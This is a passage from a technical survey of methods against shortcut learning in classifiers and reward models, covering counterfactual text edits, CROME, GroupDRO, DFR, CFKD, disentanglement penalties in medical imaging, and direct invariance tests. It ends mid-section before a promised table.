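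These edits changed the shortcuts, unlike the ideal edits in the linear model. Editors who are told to make minimal changes are probably more likely to add "not", because adding one word is often the smallest possible edit.

### Retrieval and language models

Later methods tried to widen the range of edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (*NeuroCounterfactuals*, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal and let a language model make larger changes to reviews. They report that this improved sentiment classification on both similar data and new domains, and that in some settings it worked better than human edits.

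*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) instead supplies new material to the editor, the large language model GPT-3. For each training example, a retrieval model searches 7 to 8 million pieces of text for one that resembles the example but has the opposite label. GPT-3 then receives the original, the main words from the retrieved text, and the instructions that the first study gave its workers. For a review that calls a sequel "boring", the retrieved words might include "spot on awesomeness".

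Dixit and colleagues added about 1,700 edits to the IMDb training set, an increase of 7%, and trained DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model. The table shows percentage accuracy on three outside datasets and on the human-edited reviews.

| Edits added | Film sentences (SST-2) | Tweets | Yelp | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Human | 88.2 | 75.8 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
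| GPT-3 alone | 88.4 | 75.9 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| CORE | 90.8 | 78.1 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

Training on human edits gave the best results on human-edited tests, while training on CORE's edits gave the best results on two of the three outside datasets. This repeats the difference between aligned and unaligned tests. For sentiment, GPT-3's own edits were about as useful as human ones and clearly better than those from the style-transfer systems of 2020.

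Retrieval made more difference for natural language inference. Adding 9,500 edits by GPT-3 alone lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%, while adding the same number of CORE edits raised it to 72.6%. The rules used to classify edits counted about 15% of GPT-3's edits as negations, compared with 7% of CORE's. Without retrieved text, GPT-3 tended to use negation, much as the crowd workers did. When text was retrieved by ordinary word matching, accuracy on HANS fell to 60.5%.

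Most other gains in inference were under 2 points. Some of the outside tests were also less independent than they appear, because the collections searched for text included Yelp reviews and other inference datasets later used as tests. The results on HANS, SST-2 and tweets don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence.

CORE's main weakness is that many of its labels are wrong. When Dixit and colleagues checked samples by hand, the recorded label was wrong for 41% of the film reviews and 40% of the inference pairs. In a two-class task, 41 wrong labels roughly cancel 41 right ones, which leaves a net signal from only 18 edits in 100. The harm was limited because the edits made up a small part of the training data. The same error rate would probably do serious harm in training sets where half the examples are edits, as in the early studies. It is also unclear how much of CORE's benefit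 comes from the label flips and how much from new vocabulary.

Recent methods use language models more directly. *SALAD* (2025) prompts a model to alter the parts of speech that most affect the label. For natural language inference, it only makes edits that switch between entailment and contradiction, as CORE does, so it leaves out neutral pairs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) identifies shortcuts as the two-word phrases most strongly associated with a label, then has a language model write edits that keep the phrase but change the label. Several other language models check each edit for accuracy and naturalness.

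Targeting known phrases should prevent the edits from strengthening those shortcuts. But inference has three labels, and a phrase that appears equally often with two of them still rules out the third. Checking edits one at a time also cannot detect a new shortcut, since a phrase that looks natural in one edit may recur in thousands. Finding such phrases requires comparing word frequencies across the whole edited set. Dixit and colleagues did this for film reviews and found fewer words tied to one label in CORE's edits than in human edits. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only single words, which are the simplest kind of artefact.

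### Reward models

A reward model is a classifier that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labelled, and then use its scores to train a language model or select among its outputs. Typical shortcuts are length and formatting, because the answers people preferred in the training data are often longer and tidier. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of two answers, the usual model gives the probability that the first is better as $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

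*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a form of counterfactual augmentation for reward models. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. These edits change core features, much as the crowd workers' edits did.

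They also have the same weakness. Correcting an answer or making it clearer often makes it longer, so the longer version would tend to win in the edited pairs too. CROME therefore adds neutral examples. It takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is now any good, so any remaining difference in length or style should not affect the score. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the scores, the loss for a tie is

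$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. (The paper's full formula subtracts this term, which would reward large differences and is presumably a misprint.) No one has to name the shortcuts in advance.

The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for a pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also augments the training data with comparisons that do not depend on the question.

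| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| CROME | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with three base models and two kinds of reward model. CROME had a higher average than RRM in all six cases, mainly because it scored higher on safety and reasoning. It was slightly worse on ordinary chat in five cases and worse on hard chat in three, by up to 3.3 points. With a smaller open model as the editor, the average was still 85.2%, so the gains did not depend on one particular editor.

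A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. CROME beat RRM on 21 of 23 such changes, but its accuracy still fell by about 20% from the original benchmark, compared with 22% for RRM. CROME raised accuracy overall but removed little of the sensitivity to wording.

The researchers used each reward model to choose the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and the rest were ties. This is useful evidence that the improvement carries over to selecting answers, although GPT-4 may share some of the preferences that make reward models unreliable.

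Every version with neutral examples did better than edits alone, but the best kind of neutral example depended on the test. Ties on unrelated questions gave the highest average on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one and labelling that pair a tie. The second method deals with wording more directly, but the rewrite may not match the content exactly, which would make some ties false.

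The theory behind CROME simplifies the problem by assuming that editing a core attribute never changes a spurious one. The neutral examples are included because such edits do change spurious attributes. Training the model to score two answers equally on an unrelated question also does not guarantee that it ignores length. Suppose a model's score is relevance × (quality + length). On an unrelated question, relevance is close to zero and both answers score the same, so the model satisfies every tie. On a real question, it still prefers the longer answer. The experiments suggest that training does not usually end in this solution, but the loss does not rule it out.

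Other researchers target specific shortcuts. Srivastava and colleagues cite work from 2025 that applies an invariance penalty to traits such as length and flattery. They also cite RATE, a 2024 method that estimates how much a trait affects the score by rewriting answers and correcting for errors in the rewrites. Such methods can measure whether reliance on a trait has fallen, but only after someone has identified the trait. CROME's benchmarks measure accuracy, which does not show how much of a score comes from length.

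CROME probably has more difficulty teaching a model to ignore flattery than length. Answers keep their length when they are paired with an unrelated question, so labelling them as tied can teach the model to ignore length. Flattery, in the sense of agreeing with the user's opinion, depends on the question as well as the answer. Changing the question removes the agreement, so the tie provides no evidence about flattery.

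## Comparative benchmarks of debiasing methods

The text studies had conflicting results partly because each used its own models, data and tests. A benchmark removes those differences by running many methods under one protocol. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced an influential early one, DomainBed, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They trained classifiers on several environments, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of objects, and tested them on an unseen one. Plain training, when carefully tuned, did as well on average as the invariance methods, including IRM. Delzer and Bender cite several later benchmarks with similarly mixed results.

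Most of DomainBed's datasets have no single dominant shortcut, so the result is weak evidence about datasets that do, such as Waterbirds. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and such a rule matters more when the shortcut is strong.

### Choosing the penalty strength

Suppose an engineer compares four penalty strengths on validation data where the shortcut agrees with the label 98% of the time, as in training. The accuracies in the table are invented.

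| Penalty | Shortcut agrees (98% of images) | Shortcut conflicts (2%) | Average accuracy | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 10% | 97.2% | 54.5% |
| Moderate | 96% | 60% | 95.3% | 78% |
| Strong | 91% | 85% | 90.9% | 88% |
| Very strong | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Training without a penalty gives the highest average accuracy, while the strong penalty gives the highest mean of the two group accuracies. Images where the shortcut agrees with the label outnumber conflicting images 49 to 1, so in the average accuracy, losing one point on the agreeing images cancels a 49-point gain on the conflicting ones. Raising accuracy on the conflicting images from 0% to 100% would offset a loss of only about two points on the others.

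A benchmark that chooses settings by average validation accuracy tends to make every debiasing method look no better than plain training. From the same training runs, an engineer who used average accuracy could report that a regularisation penalty was useless, while one who used group labels could report a large success.

### Methods that use group labels

Benchmarks usually compare regularisers and augmentation with methods that give rare groups more influence.

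| Method | What it changes | Shortcut labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | The weight of each example | All training examples |
| GroupDRO | The weight of each group, during training | All training and validation examples |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | The final layer only | Enough examples for a balanced set |
| Just Train Twice | The weight of examples that a first network got wrong | A small validation set |

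Group reweighting gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. If one group has 392 images and another has 8, each image in the smaller group counts 49 times as much. Oversampling repeats images from the smaller group, which has a similar effect.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) is the group-robust training that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds. At each step, the algorithm computes each group's average loss $L_g$, multiplies the group's weight $w_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network to reduce $\sum_g w_g L_g$, so groups with persistently high losses gain influence. An optional adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, because small groups usually generalise worse. For groups of 8 and 392 examples, the smaller group's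 adjustment is seven times larger.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes a network trained in the ordinary way, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The method assumes that the network has already learned the core features but gives them too little weight.

Just Train Twice relies on a first network's mistakes to find the rare groups, so it works only if that network makes some. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) tested the method on small language models with a shortcut in 99% of the training data. In one sentiment task, capital letters marked the negative examples, and the first model misclassified only 7 of 10,000 training examples. Counting each of these five times left the training set almost unchanged. Accuracy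 on text without the shortcut was 67.9%, compared with 69.6% for plain fine-tuning.

Singh also proposes penalising alignment between the internal directions that encode the label and the shortcut. The penalty reportedly helped in two settings, one of them a language-inference task with word overlap as the shortcut. All four gains in these settings are exactly 10.0 percentage points, and the plots meant to check them across several random seeds are labelled "illustrative". The gains need replication before they can count as evidence for the penalty. The failure of Just Train Twice is easier to accept because it follows from how few errors the first model made.

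### Corrections with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared corrections on five image datasets:

- squares, classified by the brightness of a small square, with background brightness as the shortcut
- faces, classified as smiling or not, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut
- faces, classified as blond or not, with gender as the shortcut
- tissue samples, classified as cancerous or healthy, with the colouring typical of each hospital as the shortcut
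- ovarian follicles, classified by stage of growth, with size as the shortcut

The first four datasets came in two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images, which left two rare groups with 8 training and 2 validation images each. The asymmetric version had one rare group of that size. The follicle data kept their natural, milder imbalance. For each of the nine versions, the researchers trained one network from scratch and then applied every correction to it.

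Two of the corrections use shortcut labels to find a direction $v$ in the network's internal features that tracks the shortcut. P-ClArC removes the differences between images along that direction. RR-ClArC keeps them but adds a penalty, which in its simplest form is

$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $a$ stands for the internal features of an image. The penalty is zero when a small move along $v$ leaves the output unchanged. It is therefore an invariance penalty that needs no counterfactual images, though it does need an accurate $v$.

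The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a form of augmentation that works in four steps:

1. An image generator, trained on the same biased data, alters each image slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, either a human expert or another classifier, judges which class the altered image belongs to.
3. If the teacher still sees the original class, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. The others are discarded.
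4. Engineers retrain the classifier on the enlarged set. In this study, they retrained only the last layer.

Suppose a classifier detects smiles by a watermark. To change its prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the generator makes the watermark bolder. The teacher still labels the face "not smiling", so the picture becomes a new example from a rare group, unsmiling faces with bold watermarks. These label-preserving edits target whatever the classifier relies on, so nobody has to identify the shortcut first.

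The table averages the published scores over the nine dataset versions, with correct group labels for every method that needs them.

| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| GroupDRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest mean accuracy over groups in six of the nine versions and came second in two more. It led the next method by more than 10 points in only two of those six. Smaller differences are hard to interpret because results varied a lot between similar runs. On symmetric Squares, for instance, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true group labels and 86.8% with nearly identical automatic labels.

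### How independent the evidence for CFKD is

Bender helped to develop CFKD, and both evaluators co-authored an earlier paper on it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five of the same settings. The scores for CFKD, GroupDRO and P-ClArC are the same to the decimal in both papers, so the later study adds new settings but does not independently reproduce the original result. DFR's scores did change, from 71.9% to 63.2% on symmetric tissue samples and from 73.3% to 82.7% on follicles.

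The teacher in most of these experiments was a classifier trained on data without the shortcut correlation. Anyone who had such a classifier could use it directly, but here it stands in for a human expert. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher on Squares with a weaker correlation. The human's judgments improved the classifier, though less than the artificial teacher's did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from the judgments, not just the extra images.

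CFKD can also require a lot of labelling, even though it needs no group labels. The later study generated four edits for each of 1,000 images, so a human would have to judge 4,000 images. Labelling the shortcut in the 1,000 originals would be quicker if somebody already knew what it was. CFKD's advantage is greatest when nobody knows the shortcut, or when a rare group has no examples to reweight.

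The method also depends heavily on its generator. When Bender and colleagues replaced it with an older one, the classifier did not improve on Squares or tissue samples. Untargeted augmentation with the same kind of image generator raised accuracy on smiling faces from 51.3% to 63.1%, but did not change the results for hair, tissue or follicles.

Delzer and Bender acknowledge that some of the competing methods were at a disadvantage. DFR's developers recommend retraining on held-out images, but here it usually had to reuse 32 training images that the network already classified perfectly. With almost no loss left on those images, retraining changed very little. Applying GroupDRO to an already trained network caused a similar problem. On the follicle data, the balanced set had 372 images, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. There, DFR raised the mean accuracy over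 groups from 72.5% to 82.7%.

Delzer and Bender's own results count against their further suggestion that retraining the last layer may be too small a change for simple features such as the brightness of a square. CFKD retrained the same layer of the same network as DFR and raised accuracy on symmetric Squares from 51.1% to 94.5%, while DFR reached 52.1%. The frozen layers must have contained the core feature, unlike those in Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs, so DFR's problem was a lack of informative data.

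### Choosing a model with four rare images

Delzer and Bender chose settings for the other corrections by mean accuracy across groups, which avoids the problem in the first table. But each symmetric validation set had only four rare images, so one mistake on a rare image changed the score by 12.5 points.

Chance therefore strongly influenced the choice. A good model that classifies 85% of rare images correctly has a 48% chance of getting at least one of four wrong. A poor model that classifies half of them correctly has a 6% chance of getting all four right. If a search includes 20 such poor models with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 72%.

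For symmetric tissue samples, the uncorrected network's validation accuracy was 99% on average and 75% as a mean over groups, but its mean over groups was 55.3% on the balanced test set. In the asymmetric blond-hair data, P-ClArC worked best at one of the network's middle layers, but applying it at the first layer gave the best validation score.

Unreliable group labels add to the problem. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by the regions that influenced the classifier. It produced no usable labels for four of the nine versions. On follicles, the change of labels moved P-ClArC from last to first among the four methods that use them, and RR-ClArC from second to last:

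| Follicles, mean accuracy over groups | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 82.7% | 76.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| GroupDRO | 79.2% | 73.5% |
| P-ClArC | 76.6% | 78.3% |

The SpRAy labels affected both training and model selection, but the researchers could separate the two effects on smiling faces. RR-ClArC's selected model scored 57.0% with SpRAy labels, compared with 68.7% with true ones. However, another of its top 20 candidates, trained with the same faulty labels, did about as well as the best model with true labels. This means the penalty had worked, and the low score came from choosing the wrong model on the validation set.

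Unlike the other methods, CFKD selected models by feedback accuracy, the share of edits to validation images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A high share suggests that the classifier now responds to core features. CFKD's selection used 800 judgments, from four edits to each of 200 validation images, while selection for the other methods depended on a handful of rare images. Some of CFKD's lead may therefore come from better model selection, and a fair test would give every method the same validation information.

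### Penalties in medical images

Rare groups are less of an obstacle when the dataset is large. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used three datasets of roughly 40,000 to 100,000 training images. The tasks, with their shortcuts in parentheses, were to tell low digits from high ones (line thickness) and to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (the patient's sex) and deposits called drusen in retinal scans (an artificial image filter). The shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of training images.

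Most of their networks split the internal features into two parts. One part, $z_1$, predicts the diagnosis and the other, $z_2$, predicts the shortcut. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2),$$

where the first term is the average loss on the two predictions and $D$ is meant to measure the dependence between the parts. Müller and Berens tried distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for $D$. They also tested an adversarial penalty, which trains one classifier to predict the shortcut from the features while the network learns to make that prediction fail. All these methods, like the rebalancing they tested alongside them, need a shortcut label for every training image.

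The table gives the AUC, as a percentage, on test data with the correlation reversed. The last column shows how accurately a separate classifier could predict the patient's sex from the features used for diagnosis, where 50% is chance.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered from X-ray features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67% |
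| Adversarial penalty | 96 | 64 | 93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52% |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 | 82% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 97 | 77 | 93 | 60% |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with a distance correlation penalty. In these AUC figures, the main evidence for adding the penalty comes from the retinal scans, since it improved on rebalancing alone by only one point on the other two datasets. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing but took far longer to train. On digits it needed 501 minutes, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing and about 1 for plain training.

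Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because it penalises any dependence between $z_1$ and $z_2$, the mismatch that Veitch and colleagues analysed. When the diagnosis and the shortcut agree in 95% of images, $z_1$ and $z_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 even if each perfectly encodes only its own label. Rebalancing removes this correlation. This doesn't explain why mutual information, which should have the same problem, did well without rebalancing.

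Müller and Berens's MMD formula compares the distribution of $z_1$ with that of $z_2$, which does not measure whether the two are dependent. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are exact copies of each other, the discrepancy is zero, so the penalty can reward the network for putting the same information in both parts. This flaw is more basic than the one Müller and Berens suggest, which is that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. The weak results are evidence against this use of MMD but not against kernel methods for measuring dependence in general.

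### Gains at different correlation strengths

Müller and Berens then varied the strength of the correlation in the training data and measured how much each method improved AUC on the reversed test data compared with plain training.

On digits, no method gained much when the shortcut matched the label in up to 85% of cases. At 95%, most gained about 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. On retinal scans, methods began to help at around 90–93%, and gains reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On chest X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%, but the adversarial penalty performed worse above 90% unless it was combined with rebalancing.

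The correlation was reversed in 95% of test images, so a network that relied heavily on the shortcut would have failed there and left plenty of room for improvement. The small gains at moderate correlation strengths therefore suggest that plain training did not rely heavily on it. At 85%, about one training image in seven contradicts the shortcut, and for digits this was apparently enough for plain training to learn the digit's shape. How many such images are needed depends on how hard the core feature is to learn, which may be why the remedies helped earlier on X-rays.

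These results help explain why the benchmarks disagree. Plain training can match the specialised methods when the shortcut's correlation with the label is moderate or when the tuning rule favours the shortcut. When the correlation is 95% or higher and there are shortcut labels and enough rare examples, even simple rebalancing clearly outperforms plain training.

### What benchmark averages hide

An average over datasets can hide a method's failure on one of them. CFKD ranks first in the table of means, but on the asymmetric tissue samples it left the mean accuracy over groups at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. A hospital with similar data would choose the wrong method if it relied on the overall ranking.

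Mean accuracy over groups can hide a loss in one group. On symmetric smiling faces, GroupDRO raised mean accuracy from 51.3% to 56.3%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. On symmetric tissue samples, CFKD ranked second by mean accuracy but fourth by worst-group accuracy.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still encode the shortcut. The digit classifier trained with MMD and rebalancing had an AUC of 97% when the correlation between digit and line thickness was reversed, yet thickness could be recovered from its digit features with 98% accuracy. The final layer made little use of that information, but retraining the layer on newly biased data could bring the shortcut back.

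Finally, group averages measure reliance only on the shortcuts that define the groups. While looking for the hospital colouring in the tissue samples, Delzer and Bender found black bars across a few images, all of healthy tissue from one hospital. In the blond-hair data, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bars or the background colour, so they could not measure how much the corrected networks relied on either.

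## Direct measurements of learned invariance

A debiased classifier can become more accurate without becoming more invariant to the shortcut, or vice versa. Researchers can measure invariance directly by editing the shortcut and recording how much the output changes, or by inspecting the trained network. Most of these tests find less invariance than accuracy alone would suggest, but their errors are sometimes as large as the effects they measure.

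### Invariance on familiar data only

Two earlier studies examined geometric transformations such as rotation, for which exact edits are easy to make. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, point out that augmentation minimises the average loss over transformed copies of the training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\ell(f(Gx),\,y)\big],$$

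where $G$ is a random transformation. A low value does not require an invariant function. A network can reach it by learning what an upright 7 looks like and, separately, what an upside-down 7 looks like, and neither lesson applies to a shoe. In their experiment, networks trained on rotated digits or rotated clothing gave stable outputs across rotations of the familiar kind of image but unstable outputs across rotations of the other kind.

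Linear models are an exception, because minimising the augmented loss gives an invariant function when the loss is convex and the transformations act linearly, as rotations do. Linear analyses such as Alavi's may therefore make augmentation look more reliable than it is in deep networks.

Lyle and colleagues compare augmentation with averaging the network's outputs over all transformations of an input, which guarantees invariance. For Waterbirds, this would mean pasting each new bird onto every background in a fixed list and averaging the scores. The average cannot depend on the original background if the edits are exact, but using the classifier then requires editing every new image.

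Their proofs of both methods' benefits assume that every transformation is equally common for every label. Shortcuts violate this assumption (waterbirds on land, for example, are rare in training), so the proofs do not cover them. The mechanism behind the failure probably still applies to shortcuts. A network trained on edited pictures could learn to recognise each species on each background separately and then fail on a new species, and a test set containing only the training species would not reveal the problem.

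In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of networks that had learned to classify digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They compared networks trained with augmentation alone, with augmentation plus an invariance penalty, and a network whose architecture guarantees invariance.

| | Accuracy | Change in scores after rotation | Similarity of saliency maps |
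|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The third column gives half the squared distance between the output scores for an image and its rotated copy. The last column compares their saliency maps after rotating them to the same orientation. The network trained with augmentation was nearly as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, but it used different features for different orientations.

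Some of the change in scores is harmless. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a network can become more or less confident without changing its answer. More seriously, this learned invariance degraded rapidly when the input distribution shifted. Invariance learned with the penalty persisted under the shift, but the penalty lowered accuracy by six points.

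### Invariance through lower sensitivity

Moskalev and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to a side effect of the penalty, which is that the network becomes less sensitive to all changes in its input. Their analysis uses a linear network, $h(x) = Wx$, and one pair of images whose difference is $\varepsilon = x - Gx$. Gradient descent on the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\varepsilon\rVert^2$, in very small steps, gives

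$$W(t) = W(0)\,\exp(-\varepsilon\varepsilon^{\top}t).$$

They conclude that the largest singular value of $W$, which is the most the network can amplify any input change, never grows.

According to the same formula, the response along $\varepsilon$ decays to zero while the response to every perpendicular change stays the same. This is weaker than a general loss of sensitivity. If $\varepsilon$ contains only the background, the penalty removes the weight on the background and leaves the weight on the bird unchanged.

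The side effect is larger when the pairs differ in many directions. Rotation changes every image differently, and a linear classifier of 36 × 36 pixel images that is invariant to quarter turns can respond to only 324 of the 1,296 independent directions. Ignoring a watermark that always sits in the same corner has a much smaller side effect, because the watermark changes only a few pixels. Swapped backgrounds fall in between, since the pixels that show forest in one picture may show a wing in another. This comparison applies to linear models of raw pixels, and deep networks may be better at ignoring such changes without losing useful information.

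Moskalev and colleagues report the same loss of sensitivity in non-linear networks, which can also reduce the penalty simply by shrinking their output scores. Dividing every score by 10 cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing any prediction. A smaller response to shortcut edits is therefore good evidence of invariance only if the response to core edits has not shrunk as well.

### Removing shortcuts from text

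*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates every step of measuring reliance on shortcuts in text, including finding the shortcuts. GPT-4o reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains "not" or "never". Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in both of two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the new text without seeing the original.

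The measure is the average change in the probability of the label $y_k$ that the shortcut favours,

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x') - p(y_k \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the original and $x'$ the edited text. Unlike a flip rate, it registers changes too small to alter the predicted label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if its removal lowers the probability by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

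On MNLI, BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Removing word overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability BERT assigned to entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability it assigned to contradiction by about 8 points. The system had found both of these well-known shortcuts without being given them in advance.

The pattern most strongly associated with its label combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither network met the criterion for exploiting it, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as evidence that models don't necessarily use strong correlations in the data. The general point is right, but this example supports it only weakly, because the average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation, and the test had only 27 pairs of texts, compared with 421 for negation.

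Edits that change the correct label can also inflate the measure. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted language-inference edits and judged that five had changed the label, typically by softening a contradiction until the pair was closer to neutral. A perfect classifier should lower its probability of contradiction on such pairs. If 10% of accepted edits change the label, they could add up to 10 points to the average drop, even for a classifier that ignores the shortcut. That is as large as several of the measured effects, but the true contribution is probably much smaller because all five edits were borderline, such as replacing "never" with "rarely".

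The opposite error is likely on film reviews, where the patterns were lists of sentiment words. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as exploited. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct because sentiment words are legitimate evidence. But BERT may still rely on these words. An edit that removes "terrible" from a negative review must keep the review negative, so other negative words remain and support the same answer. Redundant evidence hid reliance in the same way in Alavi's test with eight shortcuts.

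### Reliance that remains after debiasing

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the exploited patterns to define groups for DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data. They measured how much the average size of $\Delta p$ fell in BERT. One variant of DFR mixed in ordinary training examples, and another retrained the whole network. They also tested product of experts, which combines the main network with a simple model that uses only the shortcuts, so that the main network is less likely to learn them.

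The three versions of DFR reduced the effect by 60% to 62%, with standard deviations of about 5 to 6 points over three runs. Product of experts reduced it by 52%, but with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the reduction in individual runs may have ranged from a quarter to three quarters. About 40% of the reliance remained even with the most consistent methods. If the reduction were the same for every pattern, the 15-point effect of word overlap would fall to about 6 points.

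Even the 60% may overstate the improvement, because $\Delta p$ also shrinks when a classifier becomes less confident. Suppose a two-class model gives a label a probability of 90% with the shortcut and 75% without it. Dividing all the model's scores by 4 changes these to 63% and 57%. The gap falls by 56%, from 15 points to 6.6, although every prediction stays the same. Reporting the change in scores relative to the effect of a core edit would avoid this problem.

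The reductions should also be interpreted alongside accuracy, which differed sharply between tasks. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups act as shortcuts.

| BERT, worst-group accuracy | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| DFR | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| DFR, whole network | 68.6% | 67.0% |
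| Product of experts | 71.3% | 66.0% |

Standard DFR was the best of these methods on CivilComments and by far the worst on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the MNLI shortcuts are spread over three labels in ways that a new last layer cannot correct, whereas mentions of demographic groups mostly push predictions towards one label. They do not state which task the reliance figures come from. If the task was MNLI, DFR reduced measured reliance the most but also lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points.

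### Flipping the view of a chest X-ray

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test for images. The classifier detects fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut is the direction of the X-ray beam, either back to front (the PA view, usually with the patient standing) or front to back (AP, often with the patient lying down). The researchers selected training images to create ten levels of correlation between view and fluid, ranging from the weakest, where 18% of PA images and 10% of AP images showed fluid, to the strongest, where 81% and 0.6% did.

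The researchers used an image generator to produce a copy of each test image in the opposite view, then counted how often the classifier's answer changed. The rate rose from 11% at the weakest correlation to 47% at the strongest. As a control, they applied small shifts, mirror reflections and colour changes, which do not change the view. The classifiers' response to these stayed flat as the correlation increased, so they had become more sensitive to the view and not to image changes in general.

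This trend also validates the measure against a shortcut of known strength. However, a separate classifier agreed with the original fluid label on only 73% of the flipped images. Part of that disagreement comes from the classifier's own mistakes, but the generator probably also altered the fluid in some images when it changed the view. These unintended changes could explain much of the 11%. They poorly explain the rise to 47%, because the generator was the same at every level.

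Xing and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy misses the problem, since the AUC on real images stayed between 72% and 84%. But a classifier that used only the view would have an AUC of about 96% on data with the strongest training correlation. The much lower reported values imply that the test images did not fully share that correlation, and a fall of up to 12 points would itself have been a warning. Still, the flipped images could show that the view was the cause, which the AUC could not.

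The same study tested whether adding view-flipped copies to the training data removes the reliance. The table gives results at the strongest correlation.

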